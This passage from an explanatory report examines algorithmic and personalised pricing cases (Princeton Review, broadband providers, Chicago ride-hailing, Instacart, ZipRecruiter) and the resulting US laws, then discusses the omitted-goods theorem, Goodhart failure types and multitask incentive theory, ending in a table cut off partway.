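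Income doesn't explain this. Asian residents were 2.2 times as likely as others to face a higher price in areas below the national median income, and 1.4 times as likely in areas above it. The company quoted the full $8,400 in Flushing, a part of New York where 70.5 per cent of residents were Asian and the median household income was $41,884.

The Princeton Review replied that it based prices on its costs and on competition in each market, and that any difference between groups was incidental. It charged the same price everywhere in New York City. Although it sold the package as online tutoring, it said the tutors usually lived in the same area as their students and that prices followed local tutors' rates. It also said the higher prices fell disproportionately on journalists, Democrats and people who work in finance, too.

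That answer is rather flippant for a question about race, but it describes the mechanism fairly well. The company set prices for large regions, some covering several states, and many Asian Americans live in the expensive ones. Larson and colleagues got similar results when they left out New York. Still, the company made far fewer than 26,892 separate pricing decisions, so the exact ratios depend on its decisions about a few big regions. Separating price discrimination from differences in cost would also require knowing what the tutors earned in each region, not just the prices.

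Residents of areas with a median household income above $73,632 were about twice as likely as everyone else to see one of the higher prices, although people sometimes cite this case as evidence that algorithms charge the poor more. There were exceptions, such as wealthy parts of Dallas, which got the lowest price, $6,600, and Westminster in California, which got $7,200 despite a below-average income. The formula didn't account for who lived in each region, so it set the same price for a poor family in Flushing as for a rich one in Manhattan.

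### One price for very different broadband speeds

A company can also charge everybody the same and give some of them less. The Markup's *How We Uncovered Disparities in Internet Deals* (2022) calls this "tier flattening" when internet providers do it. The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, looked at four American providers that seemed to do this. Its reporters sampled a tenth of the publicly listed addresses in each small census area and entered them into the providers' online tools that show customers what they can buy. Between April and October 2022, they collected about 1.15 million offers across 45 cities.

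The price of the basic plan hardly varied within a city, but the speed, measured in megabits per second (Mbps), varied enormously:

| Provider | Usual monthly price | Slowest offer, per Mbps | Fastest offer, per Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | $55 | $71.61 | $0.18 |
| CenturyLink | $50 | $100.00 | $0.25 |
| Verizon | $40 | $26.67 | $0.13 |
| EarthLink | $50 or $60 | $19.98 | $0.60 |

The price per Mbps exaggerates the gap a customer would notice. AT&T customers with the slowest connections paid 398 times as much per Mbps as those with the fastest, but a 300 Mbps connection isn't hundreds of times more useful than a slow one, because most of the benefit comes from the first few Mbps. But a household with less than 1 Mbps will struggle to hold a video call, and it couldn't buy a faster connection from AT&T, which, like CenturyLink and Verizon, offered upgrades only to homes that could already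 get at least 200 Mbps.

A more useful measure is how often providers quoted the full price for speeds below 25 Mbps, the official American minimum for broadband at the time. In Oklahoma City, AT&T did this at 53 per cent of addresses in the poorest quarter of areas and 7 per cent in the richest quarter. That was the widest gap, but The Markup found a difference of at least five percentage points in 92 per cent of the 38 cities it could compare by income. It also found gaps between the areas with the fewest and the most white residents in two-thirds of the cities it could test.

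AT&T had already objected to earlier research of this kind. It told the federal regulator that it decided where to build fast networks based on household density, "not median incomes". It also blamed technical difficulties and low take-up of broadband, especially among poorer households.

To test this, the reporters adjusted for population density, the number of competing providers and the share of households with broadband. The income gap shrank but stayed at five points or more in 26 of the 38 cities. In a few, such as Virginia Beach, it widened. The racial gap remained in only 10 of 32 cities. The introduction's claim that disadvantaged areas still got the worst offers in "the vast majority" of cities is therefore too strong for race.

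Adjusting for take-up changed the income results the most, but it may also hide some of the disparity. People may not subscribe because the only service available is slow and poor value, in which case low take-up is partly a result of the company's decision not to upgrade. The model also leaves out other factors that affect the cost of laying cable, and these could explain some of the disparity.

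Competition also mattered, as the markup rule would suggest, but it seems to have affected the quality of the service rather than the price. The Markup cites research by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an advocacy group, which found that AT&T upgraded its network almost exclusively where it had competitors. Households with no other provider paid the same $55 for an older line, so comparing bills would not reveal the difference. The study doesn't show that an algorithm made these decisions.

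The results also apply only to the companies the reporters chose. They left out Comcast, which didn't offer different speeds at the same price in their early checks, and Charter, whose speeds varied but were all fast. A study of every provider would probably have found smaller gaps.

### Ride-hailing fares in Chicago

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft raise fares when an area has more people looking for rides than drivers can handle. Chicago requires these companies to publish anonymised trip records. In *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy’s Price Discrimination Algorithms*, Pandey and Caliskan (2020) used records of about 100 million trips between November 2018 and September 2019. Roughly 68 million remained after they removed shared rides and incomplete records.

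They calculated the average fare per mile for trips that began or ended in each census tract, an area of 1,200 to 8,000 people. Then they compared fares in tracts above and below a given poverty rate, repeated this for other rates, and combined the results. They did the same for race, age, education and house prices.

Trips that ended in poorer neighbourhoods cost more per mile, by 0.28 standard deviations, and trips that ended in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents cost 0.32 more. For pickups the differences were 0.19 and 0.22. By the usual conventions these are small effects. The other measures of disadvantage pointed the opposite way. Pickups were cheaper per mile in neighbourhoods with lower house prices and in those where fewer people had gone beyond high school. So whether disadvantaged neighbourhoods paid more depends on what counts as disadvantage. (An early report, Lu (2020),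 in *Uber and Lyft pricing algorithms charge more in non-white areas*, says fares were higher where houses were cheaper and people had less schooling, but the final paper found the reverse.)

The fare per mile isn't what a passenger pays, and the two can move in opposite directions. One Chicago taxi company charged $3.25 to start a trip and $2.25 a mile:

| Trip | Fare | Fare per mile |
|---|---|---|
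| 2 miles | $7.75 | $3.88 |
| 10 miles | $25.75 | $2.58 |

The short trip costs 50 per cent more per mile, although both passengers pay by the same formula and the one on the longer trip pays over three times as much in total. If residents of one neighbourhood take shorter trips, their fares per mile will look high even if the company treats everybody alike. Chicago's taxi rates don't respond to demand, yet Pandey and Caliskan found that taxi trips ending in areas with cheaper houses cost less per mile. So fares per mile can differ between areas without a pricing algorithm.

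Traffic can have a similar effect, because ride-hailing fares also depend on how long the trip takes. Trips that ended in poorer and less white neighbourhoods took longer per mile, which would explain some of the extra cost.

The companies made a similar point to Lu. Lyft said the study didn't seem to account for factors such as time of day and the purpose of the trip. Uber warned against treating correlation as causation and mentioned land use as another possible factor. These objections are fair, but the companies hold most of the data needed to answer them, including where people requested rides and where drivers were available.

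Pandey and Caliskan suggest several possible explanations for the high fares in poorer neighbourhoods. High local demand is unlikely, because there were fewer trips there, but residents may often travel to and from busy business districts, where fares are higher. Drivers may also be scarce, and if they avoid an area, even a few requests can push the price up. An anonymous driver told Pandey and Caliskan that low-income areas became more expensive after a platform offered drivers bonuses to work elsewhere. A driver shortage is a plausible mechanism, but it differs from the markup rule, which depends on passengers' willingness to pay. The published data can't confirm either explanation.

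In a later study of Chicago, *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) examined whether ride-hailing fares were too high in general. They trained a model on about 81 million ride-hailing trips, most or all of them from 2023, and used it to estimate what 5.8 million taxi trips would have cost with a ride-hailing company. The estimated fare was clearly lower than the taxi fare for 15 per cent of trips and clearly higher for less than 1 per cent. The model's typical error was more than $5, and for most trips its estimates didn't show which service would be cheaper. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that ride-hailing cost more. They didn't compare rich neighbourhoods with poor ones, so both studies could be right. Ride-hailing may be no more expensive than taxis overall and still cost more per mile in some places.

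### When poorer customers pay less

The markup rule can also lower prices for poorer people. People on a tight budget are often quicker to give up a purchase or wait for a sale, so their demand is more elastic and the rule sets them a lower price. Cinemas offer student discounts partly for this reason.

To see how this changes the earlier example, suppose that being poorer adds 0.5 to a customer's elasticity, and that the seller can tell who is poorer. The cost is still $10:

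| Customer | Near a rival | Far from a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Better off | *e* = 3, pays $15.00 | *e* = 2, pays $20.00 |
| Poorer | *e* = 3.5, pays $14.00 | *e* = 2.5, pays $16.67 |

Poorer customers now pay less than better-off customers in the same place, but a poorer customer far from a rival still pays more than a better-off customer near one. If 60 per cent of poorer households and 20 per cent of better-off ones live far from a rival, as before, poorer households pay $15.60 on average and better-off ones $16. If 80 per cent of poorer households live far from a rival, their average rises to $16.13, and they again pay more than better-off households. Which group pays more on average depends on whether poorer households' lack of alternatives raises their prices by more than their tighter budgets lower them.

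Poorer people aren't always more sensitive to price. A person without a car can't reach a cheaper shop, and a person working two jobs may not have time to look for one. Poorer people may also have to buy a necessity at almost any price and cut back on something else. A seller cares about how many customers it would lose by charging more, and customers may leave for reasons other than being unable to afford the price.

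The result also depends on what the seller can observe. The rule attributed to Staples used distance to a rival store, so a customer far from one would see the higher price even if she was careful with money. A seller that also used income might give her a discount, although many people would find that more intrusive. The Princeton Review's regions were so large that each included both rich and poor customers.

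Charging everyone the same price would help some customers and hurt others. In the original example, a seller that had to choose a single price would set it somewhere between $15 and $20, so customers far from a rival would save money and those who had been paying $15 would pay more. A single price would help poorer people if most of them lived far from a rival, and hurt them if they had been getting the discount because they were more sensitive to price.

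Costs can also raise or lower prices. With an elasticity of 2, every extra dollar of cost adds $2 to the most profitable price, so customers in an area that is slightly more expensive to serve can pay noticeably more even if they have just as many alternatives. An investigator who has only prices and postcodes can't separate this from price discrimination. A seller that experiments with its own prices can measure elasticity directly, and with enough data may be able to estimate it for each customer instead of each postcode.

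## Instacart's price tests and individual pricing

Staples apparently used the distance to a rival's shop to guess how customers would react to a higher price. A seller can also measure the reaction directly by showing people different prices and counting how many buy. In 2025, an investigation found that Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, was running tests like this on ordinary shoppers.

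### How a price test works

Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, describe a well-documented example. ZipRecruiter, a website that matches job seekers with employers, charged small employers $99 a month. For about a month in 2015, it quoted each of 7,867 new employers one of ten prices, chosen at random. These are the results for six of them:

| Monthly price | Employers who subscribed | Revenue per employer quoted |
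|---|---|---|
| $19 | 36% | $7 |
| $99 | 24% | $24 |
| $199 | 18% | $36 |
| $249 | 17% | $42 |
| $299 | 13% | $39 |
| $399 | 11% | $44 |

An extra subscriber cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so its revenue was close to its profit. Doubling the price from $99 to $199 lost it only a quarter of its subscribers. The markup rule implies that a seller with no costs should raise its price until the elasticity reaches 1, and at $99 ZipRecruiter's elasticity was only about 0.33.

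Revenue was highest at $399, but the lead over $249 is too small to trust, because only about 790 employers saw each price. In the full results, slightly more employers subscribed at $79 than at $59, which is an obvious fluke. Dubé and Misra fitted a statistical model to all the data and estimated that the best single price was $327. ZipRecruiter settled on $249, partly because similar services charged about that much.

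In a test like this, chance decides what each person pays, and afterwards the seller can charge everyone the price that earned most. Individual pricing, also called personalised or surveillance pricing, uses what the seller knows about a person to set that person's price. The objective functions are similar:

one price: choose *p* to maximise the average of (*p* − cost) × chance of buying at *p*

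individual prices: for each customer *i*, choose *p*ᵢ to maximise (*p*ᵢ − cost) × chance that *i* buys at *p*ᵢ

If a seller running a random price test also records who its customers are, it can work out which kinds of people will accept a higher price. So a company may truthfully say that it assigns test prices at random and still use the results for individual pricing later.

### The Instacart investigation

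Instacart takes orders for supermarkets and other shops, and usually pays gig workers to collect the goods. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software runs price tests, for $59 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Instacart shuts down dynamic AI pricing experiments following scrutiny of its tests* (2025). Instacart claimed the software could raise a grocer's sales by 1 to 3 per cent.

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports an investigation that the economic think tank ran with Consumer Reports and the non-profit news organisation More Perfect Union. They recruited 437 volunteers for five sessions in September 2025. In each session, the volunteers chose the same shop on Instacart and put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets at the same time. They took screenshots of the prices and left without buying anything. The sessions covered three Safeway shops and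 two Target shops in Seattle, Washington DC, Saint Paul in Minnesota and North Canton in Ohio.

Seventy-four per cent of items appeared at more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 per cent. At one Safeway in Washington, different shoppers saw a dozen eggs priced at $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found signs of similar tests at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

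Some news reports give the number of shoppers as about 200, including *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows* (Lozo, 2025) and *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (6abc, 2025). They describe the same study. The investigators excluded submissions with missing screenshots, the wrong shop or the wrong size of product, which left 193 shoppers. All the main findings are based on those 193, so the claim repeated by CBS News that all 437 were exposed to price experiments goes beyond the published analysis.

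Fortune (2025) describes Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union as progressive advocacy groups, and both have publicly attacked Instacart's pricing. Consumer Reports, better known for testing products, also campaigns for fair pricing. Their advocacy is more a reason to look closely at the figure that made headlines, a possible cost of $1,200 a year, than to doubt the screenshots. Instacart didn't deny testing prices.

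### Where the $1,200 comes from

The investigators found that the total for the same basket varied by about 7 per cent on average. They applied this to Instacart's estimate that a household of four spends $363 per person per month on groceries:

$363 × 4 × 12 = $17,424 a year

7 per cent of $17,424 ≈ $1,220

The most expensive baskets listed in the study cost roughly 4 to 8 per cent more than the cheapest at the same shop, so the 7 per cent seems to be the gap between the highest and lowest totals. A household would lose $1,200 only if it bought all its groceries through Instacart and was charged the highest total every time instead of the lowest. Each session lasted about an hour, so the study can't show whether the same people keep getting the high prices.

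It is also hard to say what people would have paid without the tests. At the Safeway in Seattle, 8 per cent of shoppers saw a box of Wheat Thins crackers at $3.99, 8 per cent at $4.31, 22 per cent at $4.69 and 62 per cent at $4.89. The average price was $4.73. The test saved shoppers an average of 16 cents if the normal price was $4.89, but cost them an average of 74 cents if it was $3.99.

Instacart said that most customers saw the standard price. In a presentation also called *Same Cart Different Price*, Gardner and Gedye (2026), who work for More Perfect Union and Consumer Reports, counter that 92 per cent of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. That figure comes from the Seattle shop. Both claims can be true, because the standard price may have been the highest one. The $1,200 is best read as an upper estimate of how much luck could affect a family's bill, not as the amount the tests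 added to a typical one.

### Income and Instacart's reply

The study found no meaningful link between the prices people saw and their income. The investigators also compared shoppers by age, race, gender and, for the Target shops, how often they used Instacart. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

This fits Instacart's account that it assigned customers to test prices at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. However, the study averaged fewer than 40 usable submissions per shop, and its volunteers weren't representative of the population, so it could have missed a small effect. It doesn't support the idea that Instacart was charging poorer people more.

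Instacart said that the tests were short and involved only ten retailers, all of which already charged a markup on its platform. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Instacart ending price test program after backlash*, the company argued that the tests helped retailers see where to lower prices. That may be true, but retailers can also learn from such tests which items customers will keep buying at a higher price, and a retailer that wants more profit has a reason to raise the price of those items.

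Instacart's statement that retailers control their own prices was incomplete. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge for its own costs, and had been testing how large to make the charge.

Gardner and Gedye point out that patents held by Instacart and Eversight describe using purchase history, age and household income. Instacart replied that the patents used broad language to keep its options open. The comparison of shoppers by income is better evidence of what Instacart did, because a patent shows what a company has considered doing. However, the comparison can't rule out individual pricing based on something the investigators didn't measure.

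On 22 December 2025, Instacart ended all tests that showed customers different prices for the same item at the same shop. Retailers can still charge different prices at different shops. Retailers and food brands can also continue to test promotions and discounts, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*.

Those tests can reveal much the same information, since giving some customers a discount means charging them a lower price. A seller can also test the appearance of a discount. In the September sessions, every shopper at the Seattle Safeway saw a box of saltine crackers for $3.99, but some saw it marked down from $5.93, some from $5.99 and some from $6.69.

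### Individual prices at ZipRecruiter

Because Instacart apparently assigned its prices at random, its tests say little about what happens when a company uses personal data. Dubé and Misra's study does. After the random test, they estimated how each employer would react to price from its answers to ZipRecruiter's registration questions, such as where the job was and whether it came with medical benefits. Their formula was:

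chance of subscribing = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *b* × price))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the elasticity. Both *a* and *b* depend on the employer's answers. Because *b* is negative, the chance of subscribing falls as the price rises. If two employers have the same *a*, the one whose *b* is closer to zero cares less about price and gets a higher quote.

The most profitable individual prices ranged from $126 to $6,292. Dubé and Misra predicted that, compared with charging everyone $327, these prices would increase profit by 19 per cent and give 63 per cent of employers a lower quote, but reduce consumer surplus by 25 per cent. Consumer surplus is the total benefit to customers, which is the most each buyer would have paid minus the price, added up across all buyers.

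An invented example shows how most customers can get a better price while customers as a group lose. Suppose a seller with no costs has 240 small customers and 160 large ones. The most that a small customer would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $400, and for large customers between $0 and $800. The best single price is $250. If the seller can tell the two groups apart, it does best by charging small customers $200 and large ones $400:

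| Customers | Price | Buyers | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, single price | $250 | 90 | $22,500 | $6,750 |
| Large, single price | $250 | 110 | $27,500 | $30,250 |
| Small, separate price | $200 | 120 | $24,000 | $12,000 |
| Large, separate price | $400 | 80 | $32,000 | $16,000 |

Separate prices give 60 per cent of customers a lower quote. But the small customers save only $50 each, while the large ones have to pay $150 more or go without. Total consumer surplus falls by 24 per cent, from $37,000 to $28,000, while the seller's revenue rises by 12 per cent, or $6,000. The remaining $3,000 of the customers' loss goes to no one, because 30 large customers who value the product at between $250 and $400 stop buying, and 30 small ones who value it at between $200 and $250 take their place.

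A lower quote also helps only the customers who buy. Half the small customers in the example still don't buy at $200. At ZipRecruiter, Dubé and Misra expected only about 12 per cent of employers to subscribe under either individual prices or the single price of $327. The 63 per cent is therefore the share who would be quoted a lower price, and most of them would not subscribe.

The comparison also depends on which single price is the starting point. ZipRecruiter was charging $99 before the study, and all the individual prices in the model were higher. Measured against $99, profit would rise by 86 per cent and no employer would get a better price. Dubé and Misra use $327 because they expected the company to find out eventually that it was charging too little. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of individual pricing, but it leaves out a price rise that mattered more to ZipRecruiter's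 customers. The random test alone, which used no personal data, led the company to charge new customers $150 a month more.

The predictions are also less certain for the highest prices. About a quarter of the individual prices were above $399, the highest price in the test, so the model had to extrapolate. ZipRecruiter's managers didn't want to charge more than $499, because they feared losing customers' goodwill. With that limit, the predicted fall in consumer surplus shrinks from 25 per cent to 2 per cent, and the predicted gain in profit drops from 19 per cent to 8 per cent.

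ZipRecruiter tried the limited version on 2,485 new employers in the autumn of 2015. It earned $41.59 per employer, compared with $37.79 from those it quoted $249. The 10 per cent difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but it is close to the model's prediction, which is a good reason to take the model seriously within the range of prices the company tested.

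The technology trade association CCIA cites the study to defend individual pricing, which it says can help poorer customers. At ZipRecruiter, the lower prices tended to go to smaller employers and those that offered fewer benefits. But these customers were businesses, so the result may not carry over to households.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered eight companies to provide information about tools for setting individual prices. Its staff published their first findings in January 2025, using documents from six companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey, according to *FTC Report Examines Surveillance Pricing and Its Impact on Consumers* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). The FTC said companies could use details such as people's precise location or browsing history to target them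 with different prices. Staff also looked at behaviour as minor as mouse movements on a web page.

The law firm BCLP said in *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) that the staff's summary discussed only hypothetical uses. The findings are therefore good evidence that the tools exist, but they don't show how many shops use them or how much more anyone pays. The study may never measure either, because the Trump administration shelved it, according to Groundwork Collaborative.

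On 17 December 2025, Reuters reported that the FTC had formally demanded information about Instacart's pricing tool, Eversight. The FTC wouldn't confirm an investigation, but said it was "disturbed" by what it had read. It had not filed a complaint when the law firm McCarter & English wrote *FTC Investigates Instacart’s Eversight AI Pricing Tool*. The day after the Reuters report, Instacart agreed to refund $60 million to customers in a separate FTC case about delivery charges and automatic subscriptions.

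Instacart's shares fell by about 10 per cent in after-hours trading following a report that the FTC was investigating its AI pricing tool, according to Inside Retail's *FTC reportedly probing Instacart’s controversial AI pricing tool*. But they were down only 1.5 per cent at the close on Thursday, the day after the news, according to RTTNews' *Instacart shares slide after report of FTC probe into AI pricing practices*. Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) later claimed that the share price had "plummeted". If Instacart had a commercial reason to stop the experiments, it was probably the risk of losing customers and attracting new laws.

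### Laws on algorithmic pricing

Since November 2025, New York has required companies that use personal data to set a price to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", with some exemptions. Groundwork Collaborative objects that customers can't tell from the notice which data the company used or whether the price went up or down. According to Consumer Reports, the state's attorney general complained in January 2026 that Instacart had put its disclosures on a page that customers could reach only by clicking on fine print.

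Maryland went further in April 2026 with a law on food prices, which took effect on 1 October. It prohibits delivery services and food shops of at least 15,000 square feet from using personal data to charge particular customers more, as DLA Piper's *Maryland’s dynamic pricing crackdown* (2026) explains. The law has exceptions, including one for customers who consent, according to Inside Privacy's *Maryland Enacts Law on Personalized Food Pricing* (2026). Consumer Reports (2026) said the law had too many loopholes and weak enforcement.

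Sellers can easily avoid a ban on higher prices if it still allows discounts. The seller in the invented example could set a list price of $400 and give small customers $200 off. Nobody would pay more than the list price, yet each customer would pay what they paid under separate prices.

New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act, signed in July 2026 and effective in August 2027, applies to any price variation based on personal data for groceries and household goods such as cleaning products. It also prohibits electronic shelf labels connected to this kind of pricing. Customers will be able to sue, including in class actions, which no other state's law on the subject allows, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey Enacts First-In-The-Nation Private Right Of Action For Surveillance Pricing* (2026).

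California's legislature passed a broader bill on 31 August 2026 and sent it to the governor, who had until the end of September to sign or veto it. The bill would stop retailers in general, not just grocers, from using personal information to customise prices. The state's Chamber of Commerce objected that it would restrict personalised discounts. Supporters replied that shops could still offer discounts if they explained who qualified, according to KALW's *California lawmakers have passed a bill to ban surveillance pricing* (2026).

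US Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a similar national ban, the One Fair Price Act, on the day the Instacart findings came out. The bill went to a committee. The EU may also address unfair personalisation in its planned Digital Fairness Act.

Limiting the data that companies can use to set individual prices could backfire. When Dubé and Misra removed some kinds of information from their model, customers sometimes ended up worse off than when it used all the data. They were never better off than with the best single price, which is an argument for a complete ban on individual prices if the aim is to maximise consumer surplus.

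Even a complete ban on using personal data would leave random price tests legal. If Instacart described its tests accurately, the bans in Maryland and New Jersey would not have stopped them, because it set prices at random. A complete ban would also not have protected ZipRecruiter's customers from the rise to $249, because the company charged all of them the same price.

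## Why maximising one metric damages what it leaves out

ZipRecruiter earned more by charging $249, which left its customers with less money. Short shifts save a shop wages but take up much of its staff's day. In both cases, what the formula measured and what it left out drew on the same limited supply, so the operator could raise its score by taking from what was left out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this is bound to happen.

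### The omitted-goods theorem

In their model, a person wants several goods and gives a machine an objective function that names only some of them. The model makes these assumptions:

- The person's true value rises whenever any of the goods increases.
- The goods share limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
- The objective function ignores at least one good, and its score rises with each good it names.
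- Each good has a minimum, below which it can't fall.
- The machine keeps raising the score until it can go no higher.

If the machine then reaches a final state, every good that the objective leaves out will be at its minimum. If an omitted good were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to produce more of a good that the objective includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

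In an invented example, a feed has 100 slots. The site gives *x* slots to posts that hold people's attention and *y* to posts that inform them, so *x* + *y* = 100. The metric counts only *x*, but the true value to users is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra post of one kind adds less than the one before.

| *x* (the metric) | *y* (left out) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 25 | 75 | 13.7 |
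| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 13.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Raising the metric from 10 to 50 helps users, and a company that tested each change along the way would find all of them beneficial. By 90, users are back where they started, and at 100 they are clearly worse off. The damage also speeds up. Users lose 0.11 when the metric goes from 90 to 91, and 0.95 when it goes from 99 to 100. Early gains therefore don't show that a metric is safe to maximise. The decline doesn't show up in the metric either, because it rises by one with every slot on both sides of the peak.

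Losing the omitted good isn't always bad. If the true value were 2*x* + *y*, the best feed would have no informative posts, and maximising the metric would produce it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the outcome of this first theorem "may not even be suboptimal".

Their second theorem gives conditions under which maximising is certain to do harm. Pushing the goods far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each good brings diminishing returns. If at least one omitted good can also fall far enough, maximising any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's welfare below any level you choose. In the feed example, the harm stops at 10 because a site can't show fewer than zero informative posts.

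Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this damage with a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and quality, and the other two can fall to zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each, for a total of 14.1. They started from a feed with plenty of diversity and well-being. Whichever two goods they included in the objective, the total rose at first but ended lower than it started.

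Real operators often don't meet the theorem's assumptions, which is one reason the cases turned out less badly than it would suggest. Gap apparently had room to improve both sales and schedules, so the two weren't yet competing for the same resources. Laws can raise the minimum, for example by limiting closing shifts followed by opening shifts. Operators also stop optimising early, as ZipRecruiter's managers did when they refused to charge anyone more than $499.

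Better information brings an operator closer to the theorem's outcome. For example, if a seller charges everyone $250, a customer who would have paid $400 gets $150 of consumer surplus. If the seller knew the most each customer would pay, it could charge exactly that, and consumer surplus would fall to its minimum of zero.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

The theorem assumes that the metric perfectly measures the goods it includes and that the harm comes from what it omits. A metric can also stop tracking what it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways this can happen, and each matches one of the cases reasonably well.

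**Regressional** failure comes from noise. If a metric equals the goal plus random error, the options that score highest tend to be lucky as well as good. When the goal and the error vary equally and both follow bell curves, an option that scores 4 points above average can be expected to be only 2 points better than average. In ZipRecruiter's price test, for example, the $399 price had the highest measured revenue, but its lead over $249 could easily have been luck.

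Manheim and Garrabrant say this failure is unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone, and suggests this failure is the easiest to beat because you can use statistics to allow for the noise. Both can be right, because discounting the scores gives a better idea of what to expect but doesn't change which option comes top if all are equally noisy.

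How much harm noise can do depends on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the metric and the goal. If huge gaps are fairly common, the very top scorers may rank there mainly because the metric overrates them. Facebook's highest-scoring posts, which scored up to a billion when the average was a few hundred, may be an example, though nobody has measured the gap for them.

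**Extremal** failure happens when maximising a metric pushes a system outside the range in which the metric used to work. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. Among the cases in this report, compulsive app use is the best match. Someone who spends twenty minutes on an app rather than five probably likes it more, but we can't safely assume the same of a teenager still scrolling at one in the morning.

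In **causal** failure, the operator's own action changes the relationship. A company that uses a map of wind speeds to place its windmills has to remember that windmills slow the wind. The staffing forecast is the closest match, because cutting staff can lower the sales that a shop's next yearly forecast is based on.

**Adversarial** failure involves other people with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the cobra effect, named after a story they treat with some suspicion. In the story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and found that people had begun breeding them. Facebook gave more prominence in its feed to posts that drew comments. Political parties responded by writing harsher attacks, and some users posted one-character comments to push posts up.

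*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online post about this classification, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" failure doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because picking a lucky winner from a price test is an ordinary statistical mistake that would happen even if nobody had made the measure a target.

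None of Manheim and Garrabrant's four types of failure fits the rosters or the Staples prices well. In their account, a failure occurs when the relationship between the metric and the optimiser's intended goal breaks down. But labour cost per sale stayed accurate, and profit was presumably Staples' goal. The omitted-goods theorem describes these cases better, because it requires only that goods share a resource and that the metric leaves some of them out. Deliveroo's reliability score partly fits both accounts. It was a noisy proxy, because attendance depends on health and strikes as well as reliability, but it also left out the riders' right to be ill.

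### Rewarding the task that is easy to measure

Economists reached a similar conclusion about people long before platforms ranked feeds by predicted comments. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers based on pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't cover.

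In their model, the worker divides effort between tasks and earns a bonus for measured performance. If the employer can measure one of two tasks without error and the other not at all, the best bonus is:

bonus = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *k*

*B*₁ is the value to the employer of one more hour on the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task, and *k* is the number of unmeasured hours the worker gives up for each extra measured hour. Suppose an hour on tested skills is worth $10 to a school, an hour on untested skills is worth $16, and *k* is 0.5. The best bonus is then 10 − 0.5 × 16 = $2 an hour, much less than the $10 the school would choose if it considered only tested skills. If the untested hour were worth $24, the formula would give −$2, so any bonus would do more harm than good. Errors in measurement shrink the best bonus further.

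The result reverses when the tasks help each other. If an hour spent on basic skills makes the other teaching easier, *k* is negative. When *k* is −0.5, the best bonus in the first example rises to $18. So rewarding one task doesn't always hurt the rest, and an employer has to know how the tasks interact.

In one version of the model, a homeowner does best to pay a builder a flat fee with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. The homeowner can easily measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without some care, and the builder has a fixed amount of effort to divide as he likes, any bonus for speed leads him to put all of it into speed and none into care.

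This depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's explicit assumption that people will do some decent work without a bonus. A ranking program, however, includes an informative post only if something in its formula favours the post, so a company can't solve the problem by switching to the equivalent of a flat fee.

The model explains a good deal about how people behave in these systems. A Gap manager whose reviews gave more weight to payroll hours had less reason to spend time making the roster regular. Amazon measured how fast people scanned but not how carefully they lifted. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, but this wouldn't help in a warehouse, where the same person lifts and scans each box.

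The paper is mostly theory and takes its evidence from other people's research. For example, fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of any extra sales, while managers of similar chain-owned outlets typically got no bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees also benefit if the business becomes more valuable, so they have a reason not to neglect it. This fits the model, although franchisees and managers differ in other ways that could explain the contrast.

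### The cases side by side

| Case | What it maximised | What it left out | Who bore the harm | Did the operator lose too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop rosters | Savings on wages | Notice, rest and regular hours | Shop staff | Probably, in lost sales at Gap |
| Amazon's work rates | Items handled per hour | Strain on the body | Warehouse workers | Unclear |
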